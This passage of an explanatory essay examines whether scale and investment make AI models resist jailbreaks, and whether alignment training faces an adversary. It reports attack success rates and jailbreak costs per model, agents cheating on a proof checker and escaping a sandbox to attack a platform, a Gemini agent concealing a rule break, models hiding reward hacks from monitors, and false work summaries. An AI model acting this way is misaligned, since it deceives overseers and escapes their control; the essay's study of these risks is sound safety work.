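The lines for larger models were higher, meaning the attacker needed more computing for a given amount of defence. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing than defending it. But that is a long extrapolation from a single defence, tested on classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, and the developer fared worse against an attack that the training hadn't covered.

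The slopes also compare growth rates, not totals. The developer runs adversarial training once and can then use the model for every customer. In these experiments, the attacker had to find a new string for each input. A developer could therefore tolerate a low slope if attackers have to start again each time, but not if they can reuse a single method.

### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

Making one kind of attack harder doesn't help much if the attacker can switch to another. *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, compared the gradient attack with two others. In one, a second model keeps rewriting the request after seeing each reply. The other just tries ready-made templates. The study included Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps.

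| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, before training as an assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

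Making Qwen about 15 times larger reduced the success of the gradient attack by about a quarter and hardly affected the other two. A single stage of training on Tulu 3, with no change in size, at least halved the success of all three. Later stages undid much of this improvement. The researchers suspect that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers made careful refusals less common.

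The study also gives a rough estimate of *a*, the exponent for attack computing in the two-exponent model. Over this 15-fold increase in size, the computing needed rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for the templates, so *a* is about 1.1 and 0.4 respectively. Three models are not enough for a reliable estimate, and the figure for templates is probably too low because the count includes a judging model that stays the same size. But against the largest model, the templates still needed only about an eighteenth as much computing as the gradient attack.

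Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Rewriting attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra safety training, compared with 98% against the ordinary version, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training had used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces gibberish.

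### The record with images

Scaling up has a better record with image classifiers. Howe and colleagues list studies in which deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled training images each improved resistance to attack.

Progress has been slow, though. Under about the same limit on pixel changes, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 to 74% by 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues published *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the early defences, has described the record as a plateau. That seems slightly harsh for a gain of 27 percentage points in six years, but 74% is still well below the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered pictures, which is close to 100%.

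Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accuracy under attack grows with network size and training data, and their curve levels off at about 90%. Part of the remaining gap exists because some permitted changes alter a picture enough to mislead people too. Howe and colleagues report that both this team and an earlier one concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. The certified networks that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 fit this pattern, since size helped them only when they had enough training pictures.

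In Bartoldson's study the larger networks also went through adversarial training. Size made a deliberate defence work better but did not replace it.

### Longer reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which takes more computing per answer without making the model larger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from FAR.AI, states that higher reasoning settings generally make a model harder to jailbreak. The model has more opportunity to detect that a harmless-looking request is disguised, and a separate monitor can read the reasoning and intervene before the answer appears.

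Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that letting a model reason for longer lowered the success rate of many attacks, often almost to zero, even though they had not trained the model on those attacks. The exceptions included harmful requests where it was debatable whether the rules forbade an answer. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it may not help much when the rule is unclear.

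The rise of reasoning in AI models may also have changed some experts' minds about defence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with Gleave, describes him as fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, and mentions reasoning as a reason for more hope.

But reasoning isn't enough by itself. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings and still found hundreds of ways to jailbreak them. Persuasion also worked on the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested. Reasoning also requires extra computing for every answer, including the great majority that involve no attack.

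### From ten minutes to seven hours

For commercial models, the time an expert needs to find an attack is often more informative than the share of attempts that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, looks mainly for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across most requests in a harmful category. The institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

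Getting past safeguards now takes much more work, at least for some models. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, both of which were supposed to refuse help with biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

This is real progress, but two models can't establish a trend. The first figure is low partly because a ready-made attack happened to exist. But the experts had also improved in the meantime, and with their old methods they might have needed even longer than seven hours. Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress.

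Progress has also been uneven. Davies described a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Since both results came from the same model, its size can't explain the difference. Developers had put extra work into preventing biological misuse, for example by adding filters that detect dangerous biology requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

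The Institute also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack. It measured ability with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and resistance with data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. It found an R² of 0.097, so ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but Davies judged the effect small compared with the 40-fold improvement from targeted investment.

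The weak correlation shows that a model's ability alone is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. Ability could still help defence moderately. The companies that made the models had put very different amounts of work into safeguards, and those differences could hide the benefit.

### A price for breaking a model

In July 2026 FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques, such as role-play and false claims of authority. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks and had an experienced tester build 500 more. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive and cyber threats.

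| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

An attacker who only wanted help with hacking could break Grok for about $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Some of the techniques came from public forums that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes.

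The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, and nobody broke either model for that amount. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand. So an attacker searching this way would probably have to spend at least $14,000, and might never succeed.

The test also used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most resistant models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. So although the results are strong evidence that Grok and Gemini were vulnerable, they are much weaker evidence that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were resistant.

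### What the Institute could see

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as searching for software flaws and developing exploits for them, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

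The two tests differed in several ways:

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Days after the system card | Before launch, over several rounds |
| Attacks | Fixed combinations of known techniques | New attacks that experts could revise |
| What testers saw | The model's replies | Also the monitor's reasoning, its exact rules and its live verdicts |
| Tasks | One message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Included long tasks with many steps |
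| Result | No universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The live verdicts probably helped a great deal. Ordinary customers can't see them, so the Institute's "within hours" likely underestimates the work an outsider would need to do. OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported before the model launched, and FAR.AI tested the model after launch.

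That doesn't make $14,000 a good estimate of an outsider's costs. A skilled attacker can revise an attack even without seeing the verdicts, and a few days of one person's work might cost less than a blind search. The Institute expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute had also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found none in that model either.

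OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take a lot of time and effort. It worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one request. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would struggle. If each exchange had a 90% chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, the attacker would get through 50 exchanges only about 0.5% of the time. Universal jailbreaks remove this obstacle, so OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on powerful AI chips to search for them automatically before launch.

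The best jailbreak it found left the model almost as good at a set of hacking tasks as it was without one, solving 83.0% of them when the filters weren't blocking anything. With the filters on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of the tasks. OpenAI then improved its safeguards and reduced this to zero, but that result doesn't show how the safeguards would do against an attack designed after the fix.

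### Jailbreaks and release decisions

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model. Fable has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic lets anyone use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only approved organisations get access. Public access to the model therefore depends on how well the safeguards hold.

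In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict both versions of the model. Anthropic disagreed. It admitted that Fable could be jailbroken and argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, but it called Fable's safeguards substantially more effective than any earlier model's. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that this position is in tension with Anthropic's own decision that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, since safeguards that people could easily get around would leave much of that danger in place.

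Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Stronger filters also inconvenience honest users. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it set the filters to block some harmless and borderline requests too, because the model had become better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards just as robust. If so, the filters had become better at distinguishing dangerous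 requests from harmless ones, which helps the defender without helping the attacker.

Three weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no particular safety problem had prompted the training delay.

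The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect greater capability alone to protect a model from attack. A model that is better at hacking or biology is more useful to a criminal who gets past its filters, so the filters have to improve to keep the risk from growing. Companies can have several motives for announcing a pause, but this one delays products Anthropic could otherwise sell.

### Scale or investment

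Comparing Fable and Mythos separates the effect of safeguards from the effect of scale about as cleanly as a comparison of commercial products can. The two have the same parameters, so any difference in how readily they help with hacking comes from the safeguards Anthropic has put around them.

OpenAI's results suggest much the same. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5, but without its filters it resisted jailbreaks only about as well and was slightly worse at refusing dangerous biology requests. Its extra protection came mostly from the filters. OpenAI reports that the newer model's safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, though they also hindered some harmless users.

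SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was also not much harder to jailbreak than the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues found that expert attacks for biology, ten of which had been universal against Grok 4.3, no longer worked reliably against Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

Prompt injection offers the best evidence that scale helps defence. On a test of known attacks hidden in search results and other tools, OpenAI's models improved from 0.42 with GPT-5.1 to 0.91 with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is a perfect score. General ability and training against these attacks both increased between those models, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. But GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller and cheaper model released at the same time as Sol, scored 0.95, so size alone doesn't explain most of the improvement.

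So defences improved in these cases mainly because developers deliberately invested in them. Scale made some of that investment more effective, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack and cope better with small variations. More computing also let OpenAI run a huge automated search for jailbreaks, and better reasoning gave models and their monitors a better chance of detecting an attack. These gains depend on a developer deciding to use the extra ability and computing for defence.

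Amodei similarly writes that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Mowshowitz doubts that careful work of this kind will be enough for much more powerful ones.

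Jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini lasted because the developers had not invested enough in defence. They used known techniques that other companies' models already resisted, so attackers did not have to improve. GPT-5.6 fits the idea of an arms race much better, because OpenAI kept blocking the attacks that the Institute found and the Institute kept finding new ones.

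## Whether training a model's goals involves an adversary

OpenAI had to defend GPT-5.6 against skilled people who kept inventing new attacks. A developer training a model to have good goals faces no such attackers. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this makes training a model's goals a different sort of problem from computer security. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks AI is almost certain to end humanity. Yudkowsky recommends a "security mindset", in which researchers examine every alignment plan the way a security expert examines a lock. Pope, who put the chance of disaster at around 5%, thinks that mindset misleads people about how hard alignment is.

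### The 99% argument

Suppose a new filter stops 99% of previously unseen attacks. Attackers notice the 1% that get through, copy them and drop the rest, and soon the filter stops almost nothing. Now suppose a training method gives a model good values 99% of the time. The next training run has the same 99% chance, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters bit by bit to improve its score, doesn't change how it works in response to the method.

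Both figures are averages, one over attacks and the other over training runs. Attackers shift the first average by concentrating on the attacks that get through, but nothing comparable shifts the second. So an average may be the right measure of a training method even though it is a poor measure of a filter. If a developer used the method ten times, and the runs were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten models had good values. That may not be safe enough, but the risk doesn't grow while the developer works on reducing it.

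Pope also lists changes that neural networks tolerate but that would ruin a secure system. Researchers can swap nearby layers of a network and lose little performance. They can train copies of a model on separate tasks, add up the changes to the parameters, and get one model that does all the tasks. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually make it produce nonsense or open a serious security hole. These examples are a good reason not to apply security intuitions wholesale to neural networks, but most of the changes weren't chosen to do damage. Image classifiers also cope far better with random noise than with distortions designed to fool them.

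Pope accepts that jailbreaks work. ChatGPT in 2023 kept to OpenAI's rules in the great majority of ordinary conversations and quickly failed against a clever user. But the pressure to break them came from the user. ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards situations in which it could break its rules, and when Pope asked, it said it would rather not be jailbroken. That answer is weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model to talk that way, and the model's behavior in ordinary conversations is better evidence.

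### Breaking points in people

No human is perfectly robust either. Pope thinks enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that nobody has good values. Decent people try to avoid being tortured into betraying their friends. On this view, the important question is whether a person or a model steers towards or away from the inputs that break its values. Pope expects developers to find it much easier to build a model that avoids attacks than one that is immune to all of them.

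In other words, good values don't require perfect robustness, which seems right. It is less clear that steering away from breaking points is enough, because an agent has to recognise a breaking point to avoid it. KataGo usually failed to recognise the ring that lost it the game until just before the capture. The assistant that sent a letter of resignation presumably didn't recognise that anything was wrong either, whereas a person generally knows when someone is torturing them.

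People also face far fewer attempts than models do. A torturer can't wipe the victim's memory and start again with a slightly different method, which is roughly what an attacker does by opening a new chat. Society can live with human breaking points partly because colleagues, courts and police limit the damage one person can do. If a single model made a large share of a country's important decisions, its rare failures would matter more than any one person's.

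The comparison is also awkward for Pope because plenty of people do wrong without anyone torturing them, like a cashier who takes money when the camera is off.

### An agent that gains by breaking its rules

Pope was writing about a chatbot that answered questions. Readers of his post objected that an agent with a lasting goal would be in a different position. A restraint may rule out the most effective ways of reaching a goal, so an agent with almost any goal could benefit from getting around it. If developers retrain the agents they catch doing this, they may end up with agents that do it unnoticed. The ChatGPT of 2023 had nothing to gain from a jailbreak, so its preference against being jailbroken had never been tested against a real incentive.

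*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Gemini 3 agent from an official tutorial, with no attacker present. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent recognised in its written reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, concealed this from the user, and reasoned about what an evaluator would be able to see. This is one agent in one situation, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

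A Google DeepMind experiment provides some evidence about one kind of temptation. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems and a shared library for their discoveries. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that they would detect any attempt. In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Other agents learned of it through the library, and over the next 27 minutes they submitted many false solutions to the remaining problems.

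Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it and 24 refused. Nine of the 14 exploited it deliberately, and the other five resisted at first but gave in after seeing others get ahead. Ámbito's *Google descubrió que sus agentes de IA podían hacer trampa* also emphasises this competitive pressure. Some of the agents that refused reported the cheats and demanded that their results be disqualified. Another 62 agents never noticed the flaw.

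These numbers give both sides some support. Some agents cheated without any outsider pushing them to, but most of those that could have cheated steered away, as Pope would hope. All 100 agents had the same parameters, so whether one cheated or reported cheating depended on chance and circumstance, such as what it had read by then. "Steers away from temptation" therefore looks more like something a model does at a certain rate than a trait it either has or lacks.

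A model's reasons for avoiding misbehavior matter too. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Google's model rejects hijacking a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model made the right choice, but one that chose for that reason might choose differently where it expected no researchers to look.

All these agents had finished training, and they were bypassing a rule or a checking program, not the process that had given them their goals. Their behavior therefore doesn't refute the 99% argument, but it does show that the pressure on a model's restraints no longer comes only from users.

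### The overseer as a target

Training can also act as a search for flaws, even if nobody intends it. An overseer is the person or model whose judgement developers use to train or check another model. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that the overseer scores highly, including any bad answers that the overseer overrates. The result is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted the score to reward.

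Pope's own figure can illustrate this. An overseer might judge 99% of answers correctly but give the other 1%, which are all bad, higher marks than any good answer. A model whose answers don't depend on the score gives one of these bad answers 1% of the time. If the developer has it write 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 answers it is over 99%. The example is deliberately harsh, because a real overseer's mistakes won't all outscore its correct judgements. But the overseer is as accurate at the end as at the start, and the search has still moved the answers towards its mistakes, just as attackers move their attempts towards the gaps in a filter.

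The 99% argument is about whole training runs, and nothing moves those towards failure. Inside each run, the answers do move.

Researchers at FAR.AI set out the problem in 2023. They call the model that developers want to align the main system, and any model that helps to train or check it a helper. Like Pope, they don't think a vulnerable main system is necessarily dangerous if its goals are good. They worry more about vulnerable helpers, because a helper's mistakes can end up in the main system's goals. They rated several schemes by their own judgement:

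| Scheme | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation extended by iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
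| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight means using models to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In iterated distillation and amplification, a model that imitates people tackles harder questions by splitting them into smaller ones for copies of itself to answer. Developers then train a new model on the results.

The incentive to fool the helper is high wherever training aims to maximise its verdict. Debate doesn't remove this incentive, since the model being trained may find arguments that fool both the person and the helper. In plain imitation, the model only has to match examples, and the nearest equivalent of reward hacking is copying them too closely, which is fairly harmless. But imitation doesn't take a model much beyond human ability. An audit doesn't give training a target unless developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, which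 brings back some of the pressure.

Pope described the training of his day as mostly text prediction, with a small amount of reinforcement learning at the end. Most of that belongs in the row for imitation, so he reasonably called it free of adversaries. That description fits less well the more a developer relies on reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the post, he advises developers who want to avoid bad goals not to reward bad actions, but he concedes that this may be hard because they often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. Critics worry mostly about a search that finds what the function rewards by exploiting it.

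Gradient descent is still a much more manageable adversary than a human jailbreaker, because it works under limits that don't bind a jailbreaker. The developer runs it, can stop it at any moment, and can limit how far it moves the model. Exploits found in one company's training run don't carry over to the next company's. Gradient descent also works by strengthening behavior the model already shows at least occasionally, so a mistake in the overseer does no harm if none of the model's answers ever triggers it.

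### How far a score can be pushed

We can measure how far a model can be optimised against an imperfect overseer before the results stop improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts the best-known early experiments, by Leo Gao and colleagues. Gao's team used one fixed reward model to stand in for what people really want, trained other reward models on its judgements, and then optimised answers against these imperfect copies. The true reward, meaning the fixed model's score, at first rose with the square root of the distance the optimised model had moved from its starting point. Beyond a certain distance, it stalled or fell.

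Aouad and colleagues asked how that distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true gain can be at most about

*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(*pM*)})

Here *σ* is the spread in the true quality of answers, *M* is the number of comparisons between answers in the overseer's training data, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. *K* measures how far optimisation has moved the model. If the developer generates *N* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, *K* is about log *N* − 1.

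Until *K* reaches log(*pM*), more optimisation can bring real improvement. After that the bound stops rising, and the developer is mainly exploiting the overseer's errors. Very roughly, twice as many comparisons let the developer search through twice as many answers. But the gains from collecting more data are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, the best gain that smaller reward models could deliver followed this pattern closely. The pattern roughly held even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it with human preferences. But if it holds, an overseer doesn't have to be perfect, as long as developers stop optimizing against it before they exceed its limit.

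That is easier if they can tell how good the overseer is, and the usual test may mislead them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied models that write stories. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on Reddit users' votes, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used the smaller judges to train the writers. The reference judge then rated the writers on the Elo scale. In one run, a writer with four billion parameters rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the reference judge would prefer a story from the version at its peak about 85% of the time.

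The judge that trained this writer reasoned before each verdict. After training, a judge of this kind agreed with the reference judge on about 83% of a fixed set of story pairs, compared with only 60% for an untrained version. Yet by the end of the run, the writer trained by the untrained judge was the better of the two, at 542. Across all sizes, judges that reasoned did better on the fixed pairs than judges that gave only a verdict, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced writers with a higher peak.

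Agreement on fixed pairs is a static test, and it has a familiar flaw. It uses stories from people on Reddit, but during training the stories come from a model that keeps changing in response to the judge.

Under a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest writers were still close to their best at the end of the run, while the four-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320 and the eight-billion-parameter writer around step 130. The larger writers may have peaked earlier because they found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues didn't establish this. Under the simpler judges, larger writers did better throughout, and larger judges generally trained better writers.

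The reference judge is also fallible. It matched the Reddit votes 79% of the time, and a check with a different model as judge could not confirm that the simpler judges were better. One of the highly rated writers began 94% of its stories with the same line. Human readers would surely have tired of that, so the reference judge probably has its own weaknesses that the writers had learned to exploit.

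### Pressure on written reasoning

Trying to train away reward hacking by targeting a model's written reasoning can backfire. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

During training, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model never mentioned rose about fourfold, from 11 to 46.

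In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the pressure probably made the model stop mentioning them, though it didn't necessarily cause the extra hacking.

If the model scored better when its reasoning left out certain words, training would strengthen the habit of leaving them out, even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything. Leaving them out was apparently easier to learn than hacking less. For the developer, the outcome was much the same as if somebody had studied the monitor and found a way past it.

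Google's remedy, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This keeps the monitors informative, but Google gives up the most direct way of correcting what they find. Mowshowitz thinks indirect pressure may still be making models' reasoning harder to monitor.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, took this worry much further in November 2026. Speaking for himself, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them.

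He said that no quantitative model supports any particular number. He put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, which he hopes they won't do. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

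He argues that an overseer who rewards high scores in training produces models that want high scores, and that these models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the next step, as Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* summarises it, a model comes to treat the restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles.

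Pope disputes the claim about what models want, because he thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Similarly, water tends to minimise its gravitational energy without wanting to, and it doesn't look for creative ways to get lower, such as digging out the bed of a lake.

This is a useful test, and some AI agents now seem to fail it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. In Christiano's account, they were cheating to get a good mark, which looks a lot like digging out the lake. The security test did call for hacking, so the agents were doing more of what OpenAI had asked for, but in a place where it hadn't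 asked for it. Christiano's hosts, summarising his lectures, say the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or want to take over.

Other cases look less adversarial. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examined models that misreport their own work. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. In a typical example, the model writes only that it will now summarise what it has done, then gives a false summary. It may intend to deceive without writing that down, or it may just have a habit that training has rewarded. Models that cheat more on tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, which fits a general habit of bluffing at least as well as a hidden goal.

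There is strong evidence that training reinforces behavior that exploits the overseer's mistakes, and weaker evidence that it produces models that pursue a high score for its own sake. Of these, only the second would make the model an adversary.

### If the model's goals do go wrong

Reward hacking might also lead to bad goals indirectly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a 2025 finding from Anthropic that models which learned to hack their rewards on coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to hack only where the harm was minor, and their rate of hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Models trained on hacking tasks with no oversight also became more willing to hack when it meant evading oversight,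 with the rate rising from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and fairly similar, so a habit of hacking may have spread from one to another without any change in the models' goals.

If a model did acquire bad goals, though, it could behave like the adaptive attackers in earlier sections, studying how its developers test it and responding accordingly. Pope accepts that a bad enough failure of alignment would make the model an adversary. But he denies that this makes present work adversarial, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the training that might produce it.

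Pope's logic is sound, but training happens over time. If bad goals formed halfway through, the rest of the training would act on a model that already had something to protect. To become an attacker, the model would need goals that extend beyond its current task, enough knowledge of its training to recognize what threatens those goals, and enough skill to act on that knowledge without its developers noticing. Pope's description of training holds until the model has all three.

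Models may already have some of the necessary ability. Google reports that it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without extra precautions, is approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. That threshold measures a model's potential to evade human oversight, not its inclination to do so.

An adversary that appears only when training fails can still undermine the tests meant to catch the failure. Suppose 1% of trained models have bad goals, good models always pass a certain test, and bad ones fail it 90% of the time. A developer whose model passes can lower the estimated chance of bad goals from 1% to about 0.1%. But if bad models recognise the test and behave well on purpose, they always pass too, and the estimate should stay at 1%. The training method still works 99% of the time, but the test no longer helps the developer tell whether this model is one of the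 failures.

The developer has advantages over the model that no company has over a jailbreaker. It can copy the model, choose everything the model sees, inspect its parameters and repeat the same situation thousands of times. These advantages would hinder a misaligned model of modest ability, but they help less against one that can reliably tell a test from real use.

### Where alignment has an adversary

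Pope is right about the part of training in which a model learns from examples. Nothing there searches for the method's weak points, so a method that usually works should continue to do so. A kind of adversary appears, even if nothing in the process has intentions, once developers select for a high score from an imperfect overseer and search hard enough to reach its mistakes. Examples include reinforcement learning, penalties based on a monitor, and repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes an audit. Developers can weaken this adversary by searching less or by improving the overseer faster than the search improves.

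A model could also work against its own developers, but only if training had already gone wrong. Pope advises developers not to create such a model in the first place, and Yudkowsky agrees with the aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve. The difficulty depends largely on the overseer, because one of the more likely ways for a model to acquire bad goals is through a training search that exploits the overseer's mistakes.

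## What a successful jailbreak or injection shows about a model's goals

Overseers' mistakes can't explain every failure of training. Nobody at an AI company gives a high score to a recipe for nerve gas, so a model that learned what its overseers meant to reward would never provide one. Yet jailbreaks have made models answer requests of this kind. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as evidence about how models acquire goals, regardless of who writes the prompt.

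### A simple rule and some cheap tricks

Inner misalignment means that a model comes out of training with a different aim from the one its training rewarded. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns a rule that produces the right behaviour in training but isn't the one the developer intended. The difference shows only in new situations. A dog that never gets on the sofa while its owner is in the room may have learned to stay off the sofa, or only to stay off it when someone is watching. In reward hacking, by contrast, the training signal itself rewards bad behaviour.

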